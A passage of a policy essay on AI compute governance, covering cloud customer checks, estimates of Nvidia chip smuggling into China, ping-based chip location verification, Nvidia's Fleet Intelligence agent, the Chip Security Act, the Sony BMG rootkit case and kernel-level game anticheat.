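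Morrison Foerster warn that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of rentals that predate it. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice will presumably comment on the rule.

### Who carries the burden

The country licences apply to lawful and unlawful buyers alike. A seller needs a licence to ship chips to a Malaysian cloud company, but not to an American-owned competitor there, as long as the required reports are filed. A Malaysian hospital or university may well find it quicker to rent from the American firm. Whatever the security merits, the exemption gives US cloud companies an advantage in the five countries. Before the rule appeared, Wang (2026) expected in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that limits on remote use could mean more compliance work for cloud companies in Southeast Asia.

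Tracing a customer's owners through several countries is routine for a large cloud company with a legal department, but expensive for a firm with a few thousand chips. Heim and colleagues reply that oversight would affect only providers able to support large-scale AI, and only customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a fair defence of their own proposal, but it fits the November rule much less well, since a firm with 750 H100s is far from the frontier. A provider too small to exceed the threshold with all its chips together has little to worry about, but a slightly larger one has to identify its customers' parent companies.

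None of these schemes covers small customers, such as someone who rents a few dozen chips, and the schemes' supporters are right to emphasize this. By excluding small users, a compute threshold protects far more people's privacy than any rule about how to store their records.

Another objection is that some providers compete with their customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models and also rent chips to other developers. They already see a rival's chip-hours on its bill, but a monitoring duty would entitle them to ask what the rival was doing, and perhaps to suspend its work. When Heim and colleagues wrote, competition authorities in the US and Britain were already looking at the ties between big clouds and AI companies. Heim and colleagues expected monitoring to make little difference to competition, again because so few companies would come under it. But those few companies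 are the ones competing with each other at the frontier. Their advice to keep verification separate from enforcement is more reassuring, because a provider has less opportunity to hurt a rival if it can only flag a discrepancy and a regulator decides what to do about it.

The records are also a security risk. Together they would show who is training large models, where and when. Heim and colleagues judge that good providers can protect their customers against opportunistic attackers but not against state-backed hacking groups, which are the most likely to want this information. New code in the kernel or firmware would be a bigger risk, since stealing billing records gives an attacker no control over the machines. The risk from the records grows if every provider has to send them to one government database.

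### What providers cannot see

The easiest way for a customer to evade an identity check is to hide who owns it. A week after the rule took effect, Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, described one company that had changed its name after the US blacklisted its Chinese parent and another that was one of Nvidia's preferred partners. These firms were buying chips, but a cloud provider would have the same difficulty finding out who owns a tenant. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cited the case as a reason for closer checks on customers that are American-owned only on paper.

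Even a company's nationality can be hard to determine. US officials suspect the firm Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, and Johnson reports that some of the chips in its $12 billion of deals may have gone to China. On the day BIS announced its rule, Johnson described Megaspeed as Chinese, while Stan described it as a Singapore company.

For risky customers, Heim and colleagues would extend know-your-customer (KYC) checks beyond a form and a credit card by borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a firm may commission an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own a client. A provider can afford this when it has only a handful of customers at frontier scale. It is harder to justify for every customer with 750 chips, so a low threshold for KYC would probably mean less thorough checks.

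A customer can also spread its work across providers, none of which sees the total. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that someone can add the figures up. The November rule counts linked data centres together, which helps with an operator that has many sites but not with a customer that has accounts at unrelated companies. Competing firms may hesitate to share customer data because of antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on what they may share. A regulator could add up the figures itself, but it would then hold all the records. Either arrangement covers only one country unless others join, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on this. Otherwise the customers with the most to hide can move to a provider in a country that doesn't require such reporting.

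Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments to hide a customer's work from the provider. It interferes with this kind of monitoring less than one might expect, because the provider can still check the customer's identity and has billing records. The provider can no longer inspect the job directly, but Heim and colleagues did not want it to do that anyway.

The hardest case is a company that owns its chips. Heim and colleagues say "compute provider" instead of "cloud" to include firms such as Meta that mostly supply themselves, and they argue that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. The law can cover these firms, but the evidence of their usage is much weaker. A cloud bill is believable because the provider wants to charge for every hour and the customer wants to pay for as few as possible. When the developer and the provider are the same company,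 nobody has a reason to dispute the figures, so the regulator must rely on the developer's word.

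## Software on the server that reports where a chip is

Regulators also rely heavily on owners to tell them where chips are. The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud firms outside the US to use a tool that runs partly on their own servers and verifies where their chips are.

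### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the size of the trade in two ways. It first took the known cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, discounted them for allegations that may be false, and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of Chinese vendors that reporters had found by the volume each one probably sells, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, which is some reassurance, but the top of each one's 90% range is nine or ten times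 the bottom.

Two alleged schemes make up about 90% of the computing power in the known diversion cases, and no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that $2.5 billion of chips went to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, but the inventory gap doesn't show where they went.

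The biggest unknown is how much smuggling gets noticed. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% does, with a best guess of 25% that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report compares the result with estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
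|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI also took its vendor numbers for that year from CNAS. Checking even a modest random sample of exported chips would measure the share that can't be found, which would be a better basis for policy than an analogy with tax evasion.

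### Timing a reply from the chip

A ping-based location check needs a landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the time limits how far away the chip can be. For a reply that takes 4 milliseconds:

- 4 ms there and back leaves at most 2 ms each way
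- 2 ms × 200 km per ms = 400 km

The chip is therefore within 400 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay.

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip's reply takes 4 ms. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 ms. It could be in either Malaysia or Singapore, since both are within range. A 4 ms reply to a landmark in Hanoi wouldn't rule out China, because the Chinese border is under 200 km from the city.

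The delay in a chip's reply can show that the chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. The owner can slow the reply but can't make a signal travel faster than the cable allows. This suits export control, because a smuggler needs a chip in China to look like it is somewhere else, and that would take an impossibly fast reply. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so the landmark can try many times and keep the fastest result. If every reply is slow, the regulator has a reason to ask questions but no proof of smuggling.

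The time the chip takes to sign also loosens the limit on its distance. If signing takes 10 ms and the verifier can't be sure how much of the delay is due to signing, the chip could be up to 1,000 km farther away. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centres they check, and the chip has to sign quickly and predictably.

The cost looks small. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a worldwide scheme would need 100 to 500 new landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, plus a firmware update that might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so some of the landmarks may not need to be built. Even the higher annual figure is only 0.5% of the $2.5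 billion in the Super Micro indictment.

Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier IAPS report, preferred timing because it is harder to fake, and judged it precise enough for export control. The report also recommended a central registry of chips. Without one, a regulator can check the chips that respond but can't tell which chips have failed to respond.

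### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence, the tool that Nvidia will require, does much more than check location. Nvidia's announcement says that customers can use it to verify "the identity and location of their products" for audits by BIS. The announcement doesn't explain how the tool establishes location, and the tool may not time signals at all.

Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance product. A program called an agent runs on the host and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia operates, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. The agent's documentation lists the following:

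- each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error codes
- the host's use of its processor, memory, disk and network
- the drivers, the fast network links between servers, and the containers (the packages in which customers' programs run)

The list doesn't include location, although the network a server connects through often gives some idea of where it is. It includes utilisation, which a regulator needs to convert chip-hours into FLOP and which billing records lack. A firm that installs the agent to prove that its chips are in Malaysia will therefore also tell Nvidia how heavily they are used. A signed reply to a timed challenge would establish their location with far less data.

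The agent needs considerable privilege, at least during installation. Nvidia's guide tells operators to install and upgrade it as root, the administrator account that can change almost anything on the host. Converge Digest describes the agent as read-only, so in normal use it should report on the GPUs without changing their settings. But an attacker who slipped malicious code into an upgrade could do a lot of damage on every machine that installed it.

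Nvidia has published the agent's source code under a licence that lets anyone read and modify it, so that customers can audit it. An operator with competent engineers can find out what the agent sends, whereas outsiders can't inspect the closed firmware inside the GPU this way. But operators can't learn from the agent's code how Nvidia stores the readings, how long it keeps them or who sees them, so they have to rely on a contract for that.

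Fleet Intelligence can also use remote attestation, but Nvidia's guide limits this to Blackwell and newer chips. Chips from the previous generation, Hopper, such as the H100, can run the agent only without attestation. Epoch AI estimates that Hoppers made up about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 and roughly half in 2025, so attestation would be unavailable on many smuggled chips. The guide also limits attestation to machines that are not in confidential computing mode, so a cloud firm that uses this mode to hide customers' work from its own staff would not get the signed reports.

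### From an option to a condition of supply

Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. TechSpot thought at the time that an opt-in tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because smugglers wouldn't opt in. Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026.

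The pressure on customers increased in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. At the end of the month, Nvidia extended the demand to all "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the US. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before congressional hearings began, and that Bloomberg saw it as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

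Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia did not specify when neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the requirement covers, or what happens to a firm that refuses.

In December 2025 a company that disliked the agent could ignore it and keep buying chips. If refusal now means no more Nvidia chips, a neocloud whose customers expect Nvidia hardware can hardly say no, and its consent means less. International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, has already agreed in principle to use the tool. Its head of global sales told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to use it would help to get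 customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". The executive also complained that honest, vetted customers in Malaysia now faced another layer of compliance, and worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region".

A neocloud knows about the agent and can read its code, but its customers may never learn that Nvidia receives the utilisation readings their work produces. Firms that installed the agent to find overheating chips now have a tool that produces evidence for a government audit. Nvidia could fix much of this by offering a version that reports only location and by stating what it will give BIS outside an audit, which its announcement doesn't mention.

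In a June 2025 report, CNAS had recommended a narrower measure, software that would let the owner of a controlled chip prove that the chip was not in China without revealing its exact location or utilisation.

### The CSET study

In October 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of ways to locate chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three researchers, explained the results to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They examined five kinds of method:

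- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, whether by satellite, by timed pings or by looking at the networks a chip connects to

They then asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the criteria, which for now would limit companies to these two.

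Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia has described it, looks more like an inventory management tool than a ping-based check. If so, it is the type of tool that failed CSET's security test. Nvidia could add a timed challenge sent from landmark servers that it or BIS controls, and Blackwell chips already have much of what they need to sign a reply.

To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Since nobody knows how much smuggling there is, a result that holds across so many assumptions is more useful than a single best estimate. But the result comes from a model, and nobody has yet run a ping-based check across a large fleet whose owners wanted it to fail. Feldgoise also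 says no one can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

CSET also found serious limits. According to Voltgrid News, its researchers said pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Well-resourced adversaries might be able to fake a permitted location. The check also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent it remotely without changing the ping. BIS's remote access rule addresses this by requiring operators to identify their customers.

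For these reasons CSET wants inspections to supplement pings. Suppose a neocloud has bought 50,000 GPUs and 49,000 of them give satisfactory replies. The other 1,000 may be broken, switched off, still in their boxes, or in China. An inspector can visit and ask to see those 1,000 by serial number, which is far less work than counting the whole fleet.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It would make location checks a legal requirement instead of one company's policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that, by Rehman's count, lets the Commerce Department choose from roughly four mechanisms, including on-site audits and ping-based checks. Any one of them would be enough. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment, up from 180 days in the 2025 version, to require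 a mechanism on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Chipmakers therefore don't have to invent a new technique, but they may also not have to adopt a better one that appears a few months later.

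Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also criticizes the text for requiring only "periodic" audits. An operator that knows when the auditors are coming can hide violations beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits. If Commerce chose only periodic audits, companies could satisfy the law with a check that a competent smuggler would pass. The dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme suggest that smugglers already prepare for such visits.

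The bill doesn't require a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. Transformer noted this about the 2025 version and added that ping-based checks don't need one either. The 2025 version also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The chip industry has opposed the bill since shortly after it was introduced. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and TechNet, a technology lobby group, called its tracking requirements "burdensome" in a letter to the House committee. They asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, and warned that the measure would have high costs and might not work. Critics of the original deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years.

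The deadline objection applies mainly to mechanisms that need new hardware. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documents, its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. IAPS thought that deploying the feature might take as little as six months. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), by a former Heritage Foundation analyst, cites the H100 demonstration as evidence that the method works. But a demonstration on a few cooperative machines is weaker evidence that a worldwide system would work, so the industry was fair to call such a system "untested".

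Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, the bill's cosponsor, summed up Nvidia's private reaction to tracking as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed this, so his account alone is weak evidence. But two and a half weeks after the interview appeared, Nvidia told its foreign neoclouds to run a location tool, so the company can hardly claim now that tracking is infeasible in general. It could still argue that a ping-based check is much harder than self-reporting, or that a legal mandate would be too rigid.

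Privacy is also disputed. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that a ping reveals only a chip's approximate region, and nothing about the model it is training or the data it is processing. The group adds that chipmakers already collect far more from their customers. This is a good defence of the ping but a poor one of the bill as a whole, because Commerce could choose a software mechanism that collects as much as Fleet Intelligence does.

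Other critics doubt that location is worth knowing, because it doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press points out that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. But the bill is about smuggling, and moving a chip to Shenzhen breaks the rules whoever is using it. The industry's worry about trust is harder to answer. Foreign buyers may suspect that any American tracking feature can do more than its makers admit, as Chinese officials already do in their dispute with Nvidia over backdoors, and some may turn to Huawei. Huawei's chips are still well behind, which limits how many buyers would leave now, but a mandate that lasts for years would give buyers more time to find an alternative.

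The bill is now close to becoming law. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other chip-export bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence package that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chair, had been the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and that the text could appear within days. The final wording may differ from the March version. If Congress passes the package this month and keeps the one-year limit, Commerce's deadline will fall around the end of 2027.

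Another of the three bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling during 2025 to export-control changes that made smuggling more profitable. A new ban may well increase demand for smuggled Blackwells while the location rules are taking shape.

### The owner controls the host

The Fleet Intelligence agent gets its information about the GPUs from the host's drivers and operating system, both of which the neocloud's administrators control. The administrators can also stop the agent, replace it or decline to install it on some machines. Nvidia publishes the agent's code, which lets an honest operator audit it but also entitles administrators to run a modified copy, so Nvidia can't assume that the agent reporting to it is unmodified.

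None of this matters much when the operator is honest. A neocloud that wants to know whether a reseller or local partner has moved chips has good reason to run the agent properly, and Nvidia can learn about missing chips from the same readings. The agent also hinders a careless smuggler, who has to keep a false inventory consistent with invoices, serial numbers and occasional visits. It does little against an owner who intended to deceive Nvidia from the start.

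Attestation helps on newer chips because the owner can't forge the chip's signature by editing software on the host. But the signature doesn't authenticate the agent's other readings, and it is evidence of the chip's location only if someone outside the owner's control times the reply. The ping-based check is stronger because it relies on a key inside the chip and a clock on someone else's server. The software on the host only carries the messages, so the worst a dishonest owner can do with it is delay them or stop answering.

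## Hidden software and consent: the Sony rootkit case

The owner of a machine can stop or edit any monitoring software on it, unless they don't know it is there or can't remove it. In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, was selling music CDs that installed software of this kind on customers' computers to limit copying. The software did that badly and exposed the computers to attack. Halderman and Felten analyzed it in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006), the main technical record of the case.

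Each CD carried one of two programs. First4Internet, a small British firm, supplied XCP, which Sony BMG put on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs. SunnComm, an American firm, supplied MediaMax, which went on 37 Sony BMG titles and over 20 million discs. Both were digital rights management (DRM) software, which restricts what buyers can do with music or films they have paid for. A buyer could play the album on a PC through a special player and usually burn three copies, but the software interfered with other programs that tried to read the disc.

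Mark Russinovich, an expert on the inner workings of Windows, discovered XCP by accident. He was testing a program he had co-written to detect rootkits, which are tools that hide an intruder's presence on a computer. As Felten and Halderman explain in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*, the program lists the files on a disk twice, once through Windows and once by reading the disk directly. If the lists differ, something may be altering the list Windows returns. Russinovich traced the hidden files on his own machine to a Sony BMG CD and published his findings on 31 October 2005.

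### What the software did

XCP started running as soon as a customer put the disc into a Windows PC. While the licence agreement was still on the screen, XCP checked the customer's open programs against a list of nearly 200 copying tools. If the customer refused the licence, XCP ejected the disc and quit.

MediaMax copied about 12 megabytes of files to the hard disk before showing the licence agreement, and left them there if the customer refused. One was a kernel driver. In some common situations, MediaMax set this driver to start every time the computer did, even though the customer had never agreed. Halderman and Felten couldn't tell whether SunnComm had planned this or had failed to test for it, but they had no doubt that SunnComm meant to install the first files without asking. This broke a promise in the licence, as Halderman pointed out in the Princeton CITP blog post *Sony Shipping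 Spyware from SunnComm, Too*.

XCP also came with the rootkit, which changed several kernel functions so that Windows hid XCP's files, running programs and settings, even from administrators. But the rootkit didn't check whose software it was hiding, so other people's malicious programs could use it too. *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) reports that one such program, which let an attacker control the computer remotely, was spreading by email within days of Russinovich's post. Attackers normally need high privilege to install a rootkit, but Sony BMG had already installed one on these computers. The changed functions also handled errors less carefully than the originals, so an ordinary program could crash the computer.

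Both programs contacted a company server when the customer inserted a protected disc, ostensibly to fetch pictures or advertisements. The request also gave the server the album's identity, the time and the computer's internet address. The licence said that the software would never collect personal information. When Halderman watched MediaMax's traffic, SunnComm's server received this data but returned only an error message. He couldn't tell whether SunnComm kept the data.

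None of Sony BMG's protected discs included a tool for removing the software. To remove XCP, customers had to fill in a web form, wait days for an email, fill in another form and install more software, and then wait days for a second email. The uninstaller they eventually received worked only for a limited time and on one computer. Customers who tried to remove XCP by hand risked disabling their CD drive or leaving their computer unable to start.

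After more complaints, Sony BMG offered uninstallers that anyone could use. Each installed a component that would download and run code without checking where it came from, and left that component on the computer afterward. Customers who ran an uninstaller were then open to attack from any malicious web page they visited. MediaMax had a separate flaw that let a user with few privileges plant code for a user with more privileges to run. Sony BMG's first patch for that flaw could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent.

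Sony BMG got very little protection in return. Halderman and Felten found that customers could easily avoid both systems, which resisted copying no better than simpler, earlier ones. Neither system supported the iPod, then by far the most popular music player, and Sony BMG gave customers who asked instructions for getting round the protection.

### Why a large company shipped it

Halderman and Felten put much of the blame on the different incentives of the record label and its suppliers. A start-up with few assets has little to lose from a security disaster, while Sony BMG had a valuable brand to protect. The suppliers also gained from every installation, because a program already on millions of computers was easier to sell to other labels. So they were more willing than Sony BMG to cut corners and push the software onto people's computers. Sony BMG could have insisted on more care if it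 had understood the software, but Halderman and Felten thought the label probably knew too little.

In their shorter article, Felten and Halderman add that copy protection would have led towards spyware anyway. Its designers have to get software onto a computer whose owner doesn't want it, and then stop the owner from removing it. Spyware authors have both problems too, and two rival companies ended up with the same solutions. This should worry anyone designing a compute monitor, because installing one on an unwilling owner's computer raises the same two problems.

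The legal scholars Mulligan and Perzanowski doubt that Sony BMG was simply ignorant. Sony owned half of the company and had plenty of engineers. Outside security reviews of new DRM were common in the music industry, but Sony BMG gave no public sign of having done one. Its suppliers' histories were enough to justify a review, since First4Internet had mainly made filters for pornographic images and SunnComm had begun by providing Elvis impersonators. The Finnish antivirus company F-Secure also warned Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October 2005, almost four weeks before Russinovich's post, with no visible result. Even after the post, the president of Sony BMG's digital business said, "Most people, I think, don't even know what a rootkit is," and asked why they should care.

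Mulligan and Perzanowski think Sony BMG more likely took a calculated risk than acted in ignorance. Customers who knew what was on the discs would not have paid full price for them, and research suggested that people gave up their privacy for little in return. Mulligan and Perzanowski inferred this without seeing Sony BMG's internal papers. Sony BMG sued SunnComm, which had since changed its name, in July 2007, and SunnComm replied that the label had had the final say over what MediaMax did. That reply gives the inference some support, but SunnComm had an obvious interest in making it. Both explanations could also be true, because a company can choose to stay ignorant by never ordering a review.

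A government that commissioned monitoring software for data centres from a small contractor would come closest to repeating the Sony case. Like Sony BMG, it would be relying on code it couldn't judge from a firm with little to lose, while data-centre operators and their customers bore the risk. The Chip Security Act would more probably leave the work to chipmakers. Nvidia would lose a lot if its monitor let attackers into data centres, so it has more reason to be careful than First4Internet had. But the Commerce Department would still struggle to judge closed firmware, and a chipmaker may want more data about its customers than the law requires. When Nvidia imposes its own tool, it fills the roles of both Sony BMG and First4Internet, and no one else is in a position to insist on a review.

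### How legal risk delayed the warning

Halderman and Felten knew about problems with XCP almost a month before the public did. According to their blog, Freedom to Tinker (2005), they delayed disclosing them to consult lawyers, which left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary.

The two researchers were worried about the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans people from bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works and from distributing tools to do so. A researcher who disables copy protection to see whether it is dangerous may break the first ban, and giving the public a tool to remove it may break the second. Both men had received legal threats before, including one from SunnComm in 2003 over Halderman's paper on an earlier version of MediaMax. Mulligan and Perzanowski think there were good arguments against liability, but a lawsuit is expensive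 even for the winner. They had advised the researchers on this question, so they aren't neutral, though the earlier threats are documented.

The US Copyright Office's exemption for this kind of research took effect in November 2006. It covered only sound recordings on CDs, was due to expire in October 2009, and didn't allow researchers to distribute removal tools. Even after CD copy protection had ended, the digital rights group CDT (2016) warned that the DMCA could discourage security research as locked software and firmware spread to more devices.

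### What it cost Sony BMG

Sony BMG suspended production of XCP discs within two weeks of Russinovich's post and announced a recall a few days later. The legal consequences took over a year.

- **November 2005:** Sony BMG recalled 4.7 million XCP discs, about 2.6 million of them unsold, at a cost that Mulligan and Perzanowski put at roughly $6.5 million. It never formally recalled MediaMax discs but stopped making them in December. On 21 November, Texas became the first state to sue, as Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Abbott Brings First Enforcement Action In Nation Against Sony BMG* (2005) announced.
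- **22 May 2006:** A federal judge gave final approval to a class settlement. Digital Trends' *Sony CD Copy Protection Case Settled* reports that XCP buyers could get a clean disc, plus either $7.50 and one album download or three album downloads. MediaMax buyers got only downloads.
- **19 December 2006:** Sony BMG settled with Texas and California for $750,000 each. It also agreed to pay Californians up to $175 for computer repairs, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006).
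- **21 December 2006:** It agreed to pay at least $4.25 million in a settlement with 40 more states, as New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Settlement with SONY/BMG to Resolve Secret Software Case* (2006) records.
- **30 January 2007:** It settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC required repair refunds of up to $150 and two years of free removal tools and patches. Sony BMG did not admit breaking the law.

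The recall and the state payments cost Sony BMG a little over $12 million, excluding class compensation and legal fees, which is a small sum for a company of its size. Mulligan and Perzanowski doubt that the law alone would have corrected the problem, since press coverage and public anger did a lot to push Sony BMG into settling.

### Conditions for a monitor

The settlements and the failures behind them suggest some minimum conditions for putting a monitor on someone else's machine. The first is to tell the owner. Shoppers who knew about XCP seem to have avoided it. On Amazon, where customer reviews carried warnings, one XCP album fell from 887th in the music chart to 25,802nd in under a month, while its sales in ordinary shops held up. The recall had begun by the end of that month, so the warnings don't account for the whole fall. The FTC made Sony BMG disclose on the packaging any restrictions,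 and describe any data collection on the screen before it began. A compute monitor's supplier should likewise list each item of data, who receives it and how often. A general promise about "personal information" isn't enough, because a company can decide that an internet address doesn't count.

Consent has to mean more than clicking to accept a licence. Sony BMG's XCP licence ran to nearly 3,000 words, ended customers' rights to the music if they went bankrupt, and let the company use back doors in the software without notice. Mulligan and Perzanowski think US courts would probably have enforced most of it. If a government makes a monitor compulsory, asking operators for consent would be a pretence, so the law should state what the monitor may read, change and report, so that operators can challenge anything beyond that.

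The monitor should be visible to administrators, because they can't patch or investigate software they can't see, and a mechanism that hides one program may also hide others. A chip has to keep its signing key secret, but its owner can still know which software uses the key and what it signs. Mulligan and Perzanowski oppose a general ban on rootkits, because antivirus companies have used similar techniques to protect their own programs and the next danger will probably take another form. A rule for compute monitors can be stricter, since it covers one kind of software with a known purpose.

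Safe removal is harder to combine with enforcement, because an operator who can delete a compulsory monitor can also escape it. One answer is to let the operator remove it cleanly and to treat the removal under the rule like any other interruption in reporting. Operators will need a way to remove the monitor anyway, for instance if it has a serious flaw or the rule behind it lapses. Halderman and Felten suggest a sunset date after which the software disables itself. They proposed this for CDs, which they expected people to still be putting into computers in 2026, but old chips also pass to new owners. The removal tool and the updates need as much testing as the monitor, and the machine should check a digital signature before running either. Both of Sony BMG's first public uninstallers lacked that check.

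Outside researchers also need legal protection to take the monitor apart, publish what they find and distribute fixes. Otherwise the DMCA, or a new rule against tampering with chips, could deter the people most likely to find a flaw. Asking them to warn the supplier first would be reasonable, but only with a deadline, because F-Secure's private warning achieved little. The class settlement committed Sony BMG to a detailed security review before it put DRM on any future CD, according to EFF's *Customers Will Get Compensation for Flawed Copy-Protection* (2006). For a compute monitor, whoever orders the software should pay for such a review and have someone other than the supplier do it.

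### How far data centres resemble CD buyers

Sony BMG's failure to stop copying is weak evidence about whether a compute monitor would work. One unprotected copy of a song is enough to spread it across the internet, but training a frontier model would take many smuggled chips.

Data-centre operators also have the engineers and lawyers that CD buyers lacked, so they can try a monitor on a few machines before agreeing to it. They expect software from their chip supplier because a GPU doesn't work without it, whereas part of the anger at Sony BMG came from people who had no idea a music CD could contain software.

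Even an operator who fully understands a monitor may have to accept it. Someone who disliked XCP could buy a different album or play the disc on an ordinary CD player. A neocloud that has to run Fleet Intelligence has no comparable alternative, so a regulator may have to set the conditions on disclosure and removal.

Flaws in a data-centre monitor might also take longer to find. XCP reached as many as two million people, one of whom wrote rootkit detectors and discovered it. Few independent researchers own a rack of AI accelerators, and the firms that do may have agreed not to disclose what runs on them. Legal permission to examine a monitor won't help researchers without access to one, so a monitoring rule should also require the supplier to give researchers test machines.

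## Kernel privilege: the record of game anticheat

Anticheat software looks for programs that give a player an unfair advantage. Much of it now runs in the kernel, with as much access to the PC as Sony BMG's rootkit had. Sony BMG hid its software from customers, while game publishers usually tell players about theirs but won't let them play online without it. Publishers have had years to find out how much protection kernel access provides when some PC owners are trying to defeat the software, and what problems it causes for everyone else.

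### Why anticheat moved into the kernel

The main cheats in online shooting games are aimbots, which aim the player's weapon automatically, and programs that show opponents through walls. They work because the game runs on the player's own PC, whose memory holds information the player isn't supposed to see.

A publisher can look for cheats from its own servers without running anything on players' PCs, much as a cloud provider can guess what a job is doing from its network traffic. But this method misses many cheats. Phillip Koskinas heads anticheat at Riot Games, which makes *Valorant* and *League of Legends*, and writes as mirageofpenguins in the company's */dev* posts. In 2024 he estimated that the best models catch only 30–50% of aimbots from a player's inputs. Programs that only reveal hidden information are almost undetectable this way because they don't change the inputs.

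Publishers therefore put monitors on players' PCs, at first as ordinary programs. Push to Talk's *The Gamers Do Not Understand Anti-Cheat* (2024) describes how an early monitor failed to stop a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. The program hid whenever the monitor was scanning and came back afterward. Blizzard, the game's publisher, only shut it down in 2011, by suing its developers.

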